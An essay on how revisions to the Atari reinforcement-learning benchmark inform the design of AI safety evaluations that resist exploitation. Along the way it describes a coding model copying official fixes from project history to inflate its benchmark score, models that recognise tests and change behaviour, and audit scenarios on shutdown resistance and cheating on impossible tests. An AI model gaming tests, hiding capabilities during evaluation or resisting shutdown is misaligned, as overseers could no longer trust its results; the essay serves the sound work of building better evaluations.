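# What revisions of the Atari benchmark teach about designing safety evaluations that are hard to exploit

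## Atari games as a test of AI, and what safety evaluations measure

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console from 1977. Since 2013, researchers in reinforcement learning have used its games as a benchmark, a shared test for comparing AI systems. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Some of the field's best-known results came from Atari games, but the benchmark also caused problems for years because an agent could score well without the ability that researchers took the score to show. Researchers revised the rules several times in response. Developers of current AI models face a similar difficulty when they test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or whether it deceives its users. Those tests can also give the wrong answer, and developers rely on them to make decisions about training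 and releasing the model.

### How the Arcade Learning Environment works

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software on which most of this work runs. The software, known as the ALE, sits between the agent and Stella, an open-source program that emulates the console. When the agent sends a joystick action, Stella advances the game by one frame, a screen image that lasts a sixtieth of a second. The ALE then returns the new screen, the reward, and a signal if the game has ended.

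There are 18 possible actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with 128 colours. The console had only 128 bytes of working memory, so a modern computer can emulate it at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times its real speed. Over 500 games came out for the console. The standard test suite includes about 60, and the current ALE supports more than 100, according to Hugging Face's *Atari Environment*.

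An episode is one playthrough, from the first frame after a reset to game over. The reward at each step is usually the change in the game's score since the previous frame, so the rewards of an episode add up to its final score. The ALE can also stop an episode after a set number of frames. Its developers included this option for games such as Tennis, where an agent could otherwise play for ever by never serving.

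*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the processing that most researchers add. Frame skip repeats each chosen action for a fixed number of frames, usually four, so the agent decides 15 times a second and learns more easily and quickly. Frame stacking gives the agent several recent screens at once, again usually four, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving.

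A standard training run lasts 200 million frames. At 60 frames a second that is about 38 days of continuous play. (Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives 38 hours, which is a misprint.)

### Outside-made games and the DQN result

A researcher who builds both the agent and the test may, without noticing, build a test that suits the agent. Bellemare and colleagues wanted games made by an independent party, varied enough to support a claim of general ability, and interesting enough to resemble problems an agent might meet in practice. Commercial Atari games, which professional developers designed for human players, met all three conditions. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) still cite freedom from "experimenter bias" as Atari's particular advantage, and they call the ALE the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning.

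As a further precaution, Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on only five games and then tested them on 50 others drawn at random from 123 eligible titles. This exposed at least one weak method. DISCO, which tried to detect the objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones. In the shooting game Zaxxon, it averaged 70 points, while the best of the other learning methods averaged 3,365.

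In February 2015 the company DeepMind published the result that made the benchmark famous. Its agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), used a neural network to estimate a quantity Q(s, a) for each action a in a situation s. Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After each move the training procedure adjusted the estimate towards

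r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Most of the time the agent simply took the action with the highest estimate. It trained on a random sample of stored past moves, since consecutive frames are too alike to learn from well in sequence.

In *From Pixels to Actions*, written for DeepMind, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported that DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games. It used the same network design and tuning parameters for every game, and was given only the screen, the available actions and the score. On more than half of the games, it scored above 75% on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester's level is 100%. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned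 to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and cleared bricks from the back.

Independent developers made the games, but the researchers still decided how an agent started, which controls it could use, when play stopped and which scores counted. Any of these choices could reintroduce experimenter's bias.

### The parts of a test

A test's protocol is the full set of rules under which a system is tested. Castro analyzes the ALE's protocol using the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over start states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. Castro objects that researchers state their algorithms in these terms but run them on software whose settings correspond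 only loosely to those terms. Changing the settings can change the scores substantially.

Five parts matter most to a tester. The start states are the positions from which an episode can begin; the original ALE had one for each game. The allowed actions are either all 18 or only those that do something in the game, of which the shooting game Phoenix has eight. The rules of change determine what follows from an action. In the ALE, the same action in the same state always had the same outcome, so these rules were deterministic. The reward is the change in score. The end of an episode, which Castro treats as one of the rules of change, can come at game over, the loss of a single life, or a time limit.

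Reporting is separate from these five and covers how many times the researchers train the agent, which of the resulting scores they count, and how they reduce scores from about 60 games to one or two numbers.

Settings differed even between versions of the software. Farebrother's *Arcade Learning Environment Challenges With Empirical Evaluation* lists a frame skip of 5 and the full set of actions for the original ALE, but a frame skip of 4 and shorter action lists for Xitari, DeepMind's version. Two groups could therefore both report "Atari scores" from different tests. Because training was so expensive, researchers often copied a rival's published figure instead of rerunning the method under their own settings.

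The main revisions came in this order:

- 2013: Bellemare and colleagues' article appears in a journal and sets the original protocol. The agent acts every five frames, and an episode stops after five minutes of play at the latest. The agent trains for 5,000 episodes and then plays 500 more, without learning, for its score. The published figure is an average over 30 such trials.
- 2015: The DQN team starts each test episode with a random number of "do nothing" actions, up to 30 in the usual setting (no-op starts). Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add human starts, for which they take 100 positions per game from a professional's play.
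- 2017–18: Machado and colleagues propose sticky actions, a rule by which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one. They also recommend the full set of 18 actions, and game over as the only signal that ends an episode.
- 2019: Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, propose SABER, a complete set of standard settings that lifts the usual time limit and compares agents with human world records.
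- 2021: Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, turn to reporting. They ask for ranges of uncertainty in place of single figures, and for the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores.

All of these revisions still measured success by the game's own score. Machado and colleagues did so while warning that a high score is not in itself a sign of progress in AI, because in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human player would consider the main goal.

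New uses of the games require new protocol choices. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on 20 ALE games. Each run covers a fixed window of 30 seconds, and the game pauses while the model chooses its next actions. A model therefore isn't penalized for slow responses, though it would play badly if the game ran in real time.

### Two kinds of safety evaluation

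*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) divides the tests that matter for severe harm into dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something harmful, and alignment evaluations, which measure whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully.

Offensive hacking is a typical subject for a dangerous-capability evaluation. Shevlane and colleagues break it down into finding weaknesses in a system, writing code that exploits them, making good decisions once inside, and evading detection. A tester might give a model a command line on a practice network and record whether it reaches a protected file on another machine. The parts of an Atari protocol all have counterparts in such a test:

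| Part of the test | Atari game | Practice network |
|---|---|---|
| Start states | Opening position | Access and information the model begins with |
| Allowed actions | Joystick and button | Commands and tools |
| Rules of change | Game program | How the machines, and any defenders, respond |
| Reward | Change in score | A check that the model obtained the file |
| End of episode | Game over or time limit | Limit on time, steps or cost |
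| Reporting | Choice of runs and averages | Number of attempts, and whether the best or the average counts |

The protocol of a capability test also includes elicitation, in which testers use prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts to try to bring out a model's full ability. The rough equivalent in Atari is the training run, which researchers had strong reason to make as effective as they could.

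Shevlane and colleagues list resistance to being shut down among the behaviours for alignment evaluations to test. A tester might give a model a long task, let it discover partway through that an operator is about to switch it off, and record whether it interferes. Unlike an Atari game, this test has no built-in score, so someone has to decide what counts as interference, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) has to apply that decision to a record of what the model did.

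Atari scores mostly served to rank algorithms against each other, whereas Shevlane and colleagues want evaluation results to inform decisions about whether to delay or pause a training run, whether to release a model, and with what safeguards. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended.

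### Where misleading results come from

Sometimes an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the test. Bellemare and colleagues compared their learning agents with simple baselines, including one that pressed the same button throughout. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best policy was to do nothing, because an agent avoided losing points by not playing. An agent that did this was doing what the test rewarded, so the fault was in the scoring.

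An agent can also do well on a test without learning the skill it is meant to measure, even when the scoring has no flaw. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on ordinary versions of 15 games, then tested them, without further training, on versions with altered colours, objects or rules. Performance mostly fell. Earlier work they cite found that agents often fail completely even when the change makes the game easier, which is hard to explain if the agents had learned to play much as humans do.

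In other cases, the researcher's choices inflate the result, rather than anything the agent does. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined two methods, CURL and DER, on a short version of the benchmark. CURL had the higher published scores, but its developers had used a more generous scoring rule that involved taking a maximum over evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues applied that rule to DER, its scores rose far above those published for CURL. Their own runs also gave strong evidence that DER was the better method.

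A tester can repair a flaw in the scoring and vary the test if an agent has learned it. Limiting flattering choices requires reporting rules that everyone agrees on beforehand. These problems sometimes overlap. For example, an agent that memorises a winning sequence of button presses has learned the test, but it could do so only because the emulator was deterministic, which is a flaw in the protocol.

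### Which error is costly

Atari researchers worried mainly about scores that were too high. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that such scores give a "false impression of fast scientific progress", and other researchers then waste effort on methods that do not work. Scores that were too low also did some harm, because researchers could drop a good method after a few unlucky runs. Both errors mostly wasted time and computing.

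A dangerous-capability evaluation does the most harm when it underestimates what a model can do. If the model in the hacking test fails because the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts, its developer may release it without the safeguards it needs, and more patient attackers may then discover what it can do. Overestimating a model's capabilities delays releases and leads to unnecessary restrictions, but further testing can correct the error before anyone is harmed. For an alignment evaluation, the more serious error is to rate a model as safer than it is. This happens when a model passes by leaving the off switch alone during the test, then interferes with it in real use.

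Both errors have become more likely now that some models can tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international assessment of that name, concludes that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Researchers did not have this worry about Atari agents, because the agents learned only to raise the score.

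Which Atari remedies are safe to borrow depends partly on whether overestimating or underestimating a model is the more serious error. This is an inference from the purposes of the tests, and no Atari experiment addresses it directly. Several Atari revisions made high scores harder to get, which was sensible for a benchmark with inflated scores. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same strictness can lead evaluators to underestimate a model, which is the more serious error there. For example, a model that needs three hours to break into a practice network will be recorded as unable to do so if the protocol allows only one.

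## Deterministic games and memorised action sequences

An agent can do well at a game without looking at the screen if the game runs exactly the same way every time, as nearly all the games in the original ALE did. A program could therefore search for a good series of joystick moves, store it, and replay it for the same score. Researchers call such a fixed sequence an open-loop policy. A closed-loop policy chooses each action in response to what appears on the screen, and researchers wanted Atari scores to reflect this skill.

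### Why the games repeat

The console had no source of randomness, so games had to compute numbers that only looked random. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that programmers commonly used a linear feedback shift register, a row of bits that a fixed rule turns into a new row at each step. The rows look irregular, but the same starting row always produces the same sequence. The starting row was part of the game's code, so it was identical in every copy.

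To avoid this, programmers advanced the register once per frame, even during the title screen. A person who started playing after 90 frames got different numbers from one who waited for 137, and hardly anyone can time a button press to a sixtieth of a second. Differences in when people started playing therefore made the games unpredictable. In River Raid they varied the enemies' movements, and in Adventure a bat stole and hid objects at random. Other games used the player's own actions as the source of variation.

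A computer-controlled agent has no such imprecision. It can start on the same frame every time and then press the same buttons on the same frames. Resetting the emulator could still leave different values in its timers and memory, but Machado and colleagues note that the ALE contains code that prevents this, so every game starts from the same configuration. Exact repetition makes experiments easier to check, but it also removed the one thing the game designers had relied on to keep players from learning a game by rote.

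### How the Brute works

Some of Machado's group wrote a program, the Brute, specifically to exploit this repetition. DQN estimates the value of an action from the picture on the screen, which allows it to treat similar pictures alike. The Brute instead identifies a situation by every action since the reset and every screen and reward that followed. It stores these histories as a tree that starts at the reset and branches with each action. In a deterministic game, the Brute needs to try a branch only once to learn what follows, whereas in a game with any randomness it would need many tries to learn what usually follows.

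After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the end to the reset and updates the value of every action along the way:

q̂(h, a) = r + max q̂(h′, b)

Here h is the history, a is the action taken, r is the reward that followed, and h′ is the resulting longer history. The maximum is over the actions b available at h′. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so the maximum ignores them. The value of a at h is therefore the most points the Brute has ever collected from that action onward, and the true best can only be equal or higher. The formula resembles DQN's without the discount for later rewards, but the Brute uses recorded results where DQN uses a neural network's estimates.

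In the next episode, the Brute follows the best path it has found but occasionally takes a random action. The probability of a random action at a given point is 0.005/log(n + 2), where n is the number of times the Brute has been there before. It therefore takes random actions least often near the start of the game, which it has passed through most often. Once a random action takes it off every recorded path, it has no recorded results to compare, so it plays at random until the episode ends.

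Suppose the best path so far earns 300 points, 200 of them after a certain move. If the Brute deviates at that move and happens to collect 250 points from there, the backward pass raises the value of every earlier action on the path by 50. The Brute then follows the new path, which earns 350. This crude search can succeed because a single action has little effect in most Atari games, so one wrong move seldom ruins a good run.

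### What the Brute scored

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN and with Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, which learns from hand-designed descriptions of the shapes on the screen. Each program played for 50 million frames in the deterministic ALE. The figures are average scores over the last 100 episodes of training.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
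| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. In both games the gap was more than three times the standard deviation of the Brute's trials, so it is unlikely to be luck. The Brute clearly lost on the other three games. It probably failed in Freeway because of how it searches. The player scores only by getting a chicken all the way across a busy road, which random play almost never does, so the Brute rarely had a good path to improve.

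Bellemare and colleagues had reported in 2015 that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. They used a different protocol, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The five-game comparison is narrower, but one group ran all three programs under the same settings.

When Machado and colleagues added sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed and DQN's barely changed, so neither earlier result means that DQN had memorised its games. The problem with the deterministic protocol was that nobody could use its scores to tell an agent that had memorised action sequences from one that hadn't.

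A deterministic benchmark could even rank agents in the wrong order. Hausknecht and Stone compared two neural-network agents produced by the same evolutionary algorithm. One had evolved on fully deterministic games, and the other on games in which a random action replaced its choice 0.5% of the time. The second agent coped better with disturbances but scored lower without them, so a deterministic leaderboard would have put the more fragile agent first.

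Memorisation could also account for most of a score when it was only one component of a learning system. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen et al., 2017) describes an agent for Ms. Pac-Man that learned separately about pellets, fruit and ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues then added a component that recorded the actions the agent used to clear a level and replayed them whenever it met that level again, so the agent had to solve each level only once. They acknowledged that this component did not generalise. According to *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore* (Irpan, 2018), it raised the score from about 25,000 points to 1 million. The human high score was 266,330.

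### Go-Explore and the use of saved positions

Irpan was writing about a newer result that had started an argument over determinism. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, November 2018) reported record scores on two games whose rewards are so rare that ordinary trial and error fails. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player collects keys and explores a maze of rooms, ordinary methods scored 400 points or fewer. Pitfall has 32 rewards scattered over 255 rooms and many small penalties, so most agents learned to stand still.

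Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. Its basic version shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 grey squares and treats screens that then look alike as the same place. The program picks a place from the archive, returns to it, and takes random actions from there. It adds any new places to the archive and replaces the stored route to an old place when it finds a better one. To return to a place, it loads a saved copy of the game. It could also replay the actions that led there, since the game is deterministic, but loading was 45 times faster on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

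This search uses no neural network, and the list of actions it produces fails after the slightest disturbance. In a second phase, Lehman and colleagues therefore trained a network to imitate the list. The network started near the end of the recorded route, and each time it could reliably finish, it started a little further back, until it could play the whole route. Each training episode also began with a random no-op start, so that the network could not rely on a single fixed sequence.

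The resulting networks averaged 35,410 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,347 for the best earlier method. Another version used extra information during the search, such as the player's position and the number of keys held. Its networks averaged 469,209 points, and some passed 2 million, above the human record of 1,219,200.

Irpan objected that this comparison was uneven. The earlier record came from agents tested with sticky actions, while Go-Explore had been tested only with random starts. In December, Lehman and colleagues added results with sticky actions, first for the existing networks and then for networks trained with sticky actions in the second phase.

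| Average score | Random starts only | Sticky actions, existing network | Sticky actions, network trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, extra information | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, extra information | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

The existing networks lost between 45% and 85% of their scores. Random starts had evidently not stopped them from relying on a predictable game. Training with sticky actions recovered most of the loss in two of the three cases, and all the new scores were well above the earlier records.

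### Whether determinism is acceptable in training

That settled the question of the test, but the search still ran on a deterministic game with saved positions. Lehman and colleagues argued that this is legitimate whenever a simulator is available. Someone who wants a robot that reliably finds disaster survivors cares whether the finished robot copes with an unpredictable world, not whether it first learned in a predictable one. Present methods also need enormous amounts of practice and take unsafe actions while learning, so most training will happen in simulators. They accepted that some agents must learn directly in the real world, and proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases.

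Irpan doubted that a solution found in a deterministic environment can always be made robust afterwards. In his example, an archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. With no wind, the search will settle on the tiny one. If the wind then picks up, further training will keep refining a shot that nobody can make reliably, when the better plan is to switch to the wide target.

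He also had a more basic objection, that researchers used Montezuma's Revenge to develop methods for other problems and did not need anyone to finish the game itself. Many of those problems have no saved positions to return to, so a method that depends on them will not carry over to those. Toromanoff and colleagues took the same view in SABER, whose rules require the same conditions in training and testing because that is closer to realistic tasks.

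*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on both objections. The team ran the full method on eleven hard games and tested the final networks with sticky actions. If the archery problem were common, the networks should have scored well below the action lists they learned from. They scored higher in seven games, the same in Freeway, and lower in Gravitar, Solaris and Venture. The comparison slightly favours the networks, since each learned from ten separate searches and could follow the best. Even so, the archery problem seems to have been uncommon in these games. The team also built a version that learns to travel back to a place instead of loading a saved state, so it can handle randomness throughout training.

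The same experiments show how deterministic scores can mislead. Using only the search phase, with random actions and saved positions, the team found action lists that beat human scores on all 55 games it tried. Under a protocol that allowed loading and had no randomness, a program that could not react to the screen could have appeared superhuman on all of them.

Judging by the purpose of such tests, Lehman and colleagues' position fits a dangerous-capability evaluation better than SABER's does. An attacker who can obtain a copy of the target's software can rehearse on it privately, return to the same point after each failure, and use the finished attack only once. A tester who forbids rehearsal as an unrealistic way to learn may therefore underestimate what the model can help an attacker do. The tester should still run the finished attack against a target that differs somewhat from the copy,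 as a real one would.

### Tests with public answers

A similar problem arises when language models are tested on fixed tasks with published answers. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. In each task, the model receives a real problem report from a software project and must change the code to fix the problem. The project's own tests are then run to check the fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the most widely used version, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects, all checked by human reviewers. Because the projects are open source, the correct fixes are public.

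A model can find such a fix during the test. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported score of 81.4%. The model produced roughly a quarter of its correct answers by running a command that lists a project's past changes and copying the official fix from the list. Without those answers, its score would drop by about 20 percentage points to near 61%, although it might have solved some of the tasks unaided.

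Wang and colleagues list this as one of eight recurring flaws in tests of AI agents and call it "answers shipped with the test". It covers any solution the agent can reach, whether in a local file or at a public web address. They also built a tool that directs a coding agent to search for such flaws, and it found leaked answers in WebArena, a test of web navigation. Test designers can correct this kind of flaw by deleting the later history of a project, moving the answers to another machine, or blocking internet access. Anyone who reads the session's record can also see the command used to copy the answer.

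The answer may instead have been in the model's training data, which leaves no visible sign. This was one of two reasons OpenAI gave in February 2026 for dropping SWE-bench Verified, which it had published in August 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. It compares the problem to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they have an advantage over students who never saw them.

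OpenAI's other reason concerned the tests used to judge the fixes. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. The affected tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, close to the 19% that the best model still failed. Wang and colleagues instead report that the audit found tests that wrong solutions could pass.

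These two faults push the score in opposite directions, and they may also interact. If a test accepts only fixes that closely follow the official one, a model that remembers that fix will pass where a capable programmer who solves the problem differently will fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore partly reflect better memory of the answers. This last point is an inference from OpenAI's two findings, but it is another reason to distrust small differences between leading models. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

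This also affects safety work. OpenAI states that tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous programming is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks from its models. A contaminated benchmark can make that progress look faster than it is, and faulty tests can make it look as though it has stopped.

The parallel with the Brute is only partial. Atari researchers expected an agent to train on the same game they would test it on, and the flaw was that the protocol rewarded rote learning as highly as skill. In a programming test, any training on the test tasks breaks the rules. The Brute also relied purely on memorisation, so adding one source of randomness was enough to expose it. A language model may reproduce part of a memorised solution and work out the rest, so there is no clear line between recalled and solved tasks.

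### When recall is itself the danger

Most benchmarks are meant to measure how a system will do on new problems, and a memorised answer is no evidence of that. A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure what a person could achieve with the model's help, so a memorised answer is sometimes fully valid evidence. Someone who wants to make a toxin gets the same help from the model's instructions whether it memorised them or worked them out.

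A memorised solution can still be evidence of hacking ability, depending on what the model remembers. In the practice network from the previous section, success means reaching a protected file. If the network comes from a public competition, contestants may have published both the file's contents and the method of reaching it. Repeating the contents from memory shows nothing about whether a model can hack, but recalling the method may show a good deal. If the method exploits a weakness in common software, it will also work on real machines whose owners have not installed the patch.

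Reciting a published recipe sometimes adds little danger, because the recipe is available without the model. But a model can also find the right recipe among many wrong ones, explain it to someone without training, and help when a step fails. To measure that help, a tester needs problems whose answers are not public, such as a laboratory procedure with a newly introduced fault. Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks measure different things, and a tester who discards every success on a familiar task risks underestimating the model.

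In alignment evaluations, there is no such reason to count recall as success. If a model's training data describes the off-switch test and the behaviour testers hope to see, the model may leave the switch alone because it has learned that this is the expected response. Its good result would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in a situation nobody has written about.

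## Start conditions: random delays, human positions and realistic openings

An agent can memorise a single sequence of moves for a game only because every episode begins at the same point. Atari researchers first tried to fix this by varying the starting point without changing the game itself. They either delayed the agent's first move by a random amount or started the agent partway through a human player's game.

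### No-op starts and human starts

The DQN team used no-op starts, in which the agent begins with up to 30 "do nothing" actions. The delay is at most half a second if each action lasts one frame. Objects on the screen may move in that time, so the agent starts from a slightly different game state, much as human players did because their timing was imprecise.

The agent then played until the game ended, for at most five minutes, and the researchers averaged its score over 30 episodes. The agent also took a random action in 5% of its decisions, which added a second source of variation.

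Nair and colleagues wanted to test how agents cope with situations they might not have trained on. For each game, they picked 100 positions at random from a professional's play and started one episode from each. An episode ended at game over or after 30 minutes, including the time the professional had taken to reach the position. Only points the agent itself won counted towards its score. Nair and colleagues also ran a random player from the same positions to set the zero point of the human-normalised scale.

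Researchers kept using both methods. *Rainbow* (2017), which combined several improvements to DQN in one agent, reports separate results for no-op starts and human starts.

### How the scores changed

The best-known comparison of the two comes from van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, who had found a flaw in DQN. Its update uses the highest of several estimates, and the highest is often one that happens to be too high. If all m available actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. With 18 actions, that is about 0.89. Their agent, Double DQN, instead adjusts its estimates towards

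r + γ · Q⁻(s′, a*)

where a* is the action that the current network rates highest in the new situation s′, and Q⁻ is the value that an older copy of the network gives to that action. An action that one network overrates by chance is less likely to look equally good to the other.

The table gives each agent's median human-normalised score over 49 games. Gorila is Nair and colleagues' own version of DQN, trained with 100 copies of the agent playing in parallel.

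| Agent | No-op starts, 5 minutes | Human starts, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Gorila | 96% | 78% |
| Double DQN | 114.7% | 88.4% |

With human starts, DQN's median fell by about half and Double DQN's by less than a quarter. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that Double DQN was more robust and that its solutions did not seem to exploit the games' determinism. They also report 116.7% for a tuned version with human starts. The tuning included cutting random actions during the test from 5% to 0.1%, so this figure can't be fairly compared with the 114.7% in the no-op column.

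The table is better for comparing agents than for comparing start types, because play could also last six times as long and the professional's reference score was different. In Assault, DQN scored almost the same under both methods (3,359 and 3,332 points), but its normalised score rose from 246% to 685% because the professional's score had dropped from 1,496 to 629. In Beam Rider, DQN's points rose by a quarter while its normalised score fell from 120% to 57%.

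Some of the drop was real, however. DQN scored below the random player in none of the 49 games with no-op starts, but in seven with human starts. Its score in Asterix fell from 6,012 to 125, while the random player scored 165 from the same positions. In Wizard of Wor it fell from 3,393 to 246, against 804 for the random player. A longer time limit or a different reference score cannot explain why a trained agent did worse than random play.

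DQN probably scored lower from human starts because a professional player reaches positions unlike anything it had met in training. The drop doesn't show that DQN had been replaying memorised sequences, which would soon have failed in the no-op test too. DQN made 15 decisions a second, each with a 5% chance of a random action, so its chance of getting through ten seconds without one was less than 1 in 2,000. Gorila beat DQN on 31 games with no-op starts but on 41 with human starts. Nair and colleagues similarly suggest this may be because Gorila's 100 parallel players had seen many more situations.

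### Why the games stayed deterministic

Neither method changes what happens after the start. A delay of 0 to 30 actions gives 31 possible openings, each leading to a deterministic game. An agent that has memorised an action sequence for each needs to watch the screen only until it can tell which opening it has, and can then play the rest without looking. In Freeway it doesn't need to watch at all, because according to Machado and colleagues the delay has no effect there. They say no-op starts prevent only the simplest kind of memorised play.

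Human starts raise the number of sequences to 100. Machado and colleagues write that programs like the Brute still perform well under either method. For human starts, this assumes the program can practise from the test positions. It can't memorise sequences for positions that the testers keep secret, but this protection ends once they publish the positions or reuse them in training.

Varying the start also does not prevent tricks that depend on exact timing. In Q\*bert, an agent can exploit a bug with a perfectly timed series of actions from any starting position, as long as the game responds predictably. Random delays did not stop the Go-Explore networks from relying on exact timing. Preventing this takes randomness during play, which sticky actions later provided.

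Machado and colleagues had two further objections to human starts. The first is that scores from different positions are not comparable. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so an agent that takes over at 15 points can win at most six more. An average over 100 positions therefore combines games with different maximum scores.

The second objection is that someone has to choose the positions, and it is hard to find meaningful ones that are free of the researcher's bias. Sampling them at random does not remove the bias entirely, because the researchers still choose whose play to sample.

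### Where a capability test begins

For a language model, the start state is everything in place before its first response, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), any earlier conversation, and the files and tools it can access. In a long task, the start state can also include work someone has already done.

Starting partway through is useful in a dangerous-capability evaluation because one hard step can keep testers from seeing how well a model handles the later ones. Suppose an attack on the practice network has four stages, and a model completes the first, second and fourth in 90% of attempts but the third in only 10%. It will complete the whole attack about 7% of the time. If the testers make ten full attempts, there is a 47% chance that all ten fail, and they may then conclude that the model poses little danger. If they also start some runs just after the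 third stage, they will find that the model completes about 90% of those.

That second result estimates how much the model could help someone who has already got past the third stage, such as a skilled attacker. It does not mean that the model could carry out the attack alone. Multiplying the success rates of the separate stages gives an estimate for the whole attack only if each prepared position resembles what the model would have left behind itself. Testers usually prepare a tidy position, but a model that got there itself might have set off alarms, which would make the estimate too high, or learned something useful about the network, which would make it too low.

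Partial solutions work similarly. A tester might tell the model which program contains the weakness and leave it to write the attack. The result then depends on how much of the problem the hint solved, so testers should record the smallest hint the model needs to succeed. As with Pong, they should report results from different starting points separately instead of averaging them.

The help a tester may give depends on the capability being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, places the model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By that description, testers should supply the tools, but a success that depended on step-by-step hints would not show that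 a model had reached the level, though it could still be a warning that the model was close.

### Invented situations with real materials

Most alignment evaluations start from a situation that a researcher has made up. In Petri, for example, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, a researcher writes a short scenario called a seed instruction. A model called the auditor acts it out by playing the user and inventing the results of any tool calls, and another model then judges the transcript. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a library of 181 seeds. Anthropic ran each seed with two auditors, which gave 362 conversations for every model tested.

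The auditor improvises, so the same seed leads to a different conversation each time, but the situations still come from a fixed list. Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could provoke a given behaviour. The professional's starting positions in Atari raised the same problem. We can use either set of starts to rank the systems tested, but not to establish how often something will happen in ordinary use.

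For the new version, Anthropic revised the seeds to make them more realistic, often by moving the opportunity for bad behaviour to later in the conversation and surrounding it with routine material. Several models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity. Testers therefore need to check that a model noticed the opportunity before they count its restraint in its favour.

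Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, changed the materials an audit starts with by giving Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to use instead of inventing its own. In five scenarios, the model had to make a program pass an impossible test and was told not to alter the tests. To measure realism, they showed a judge model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was the audit. The judge picked the wrong transcript in 4.6% of pairs with Petri's invented materials and in 32.8% with real ones; guessing would give 50%.

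The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated did not change significantly. Real materials also did little for a scenario in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down and could prevent it. The audit passed as real in almost no pairs. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the share to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The situation itself seems to have revealed that it was a test. Kissane and colleagues compared each audit with only 25 to 30 real transcripts, so the percentages could differ with another sample. Anthropic has since released an add-on for Petri that can run tests with a model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it.

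### Tests that begin in real conversations

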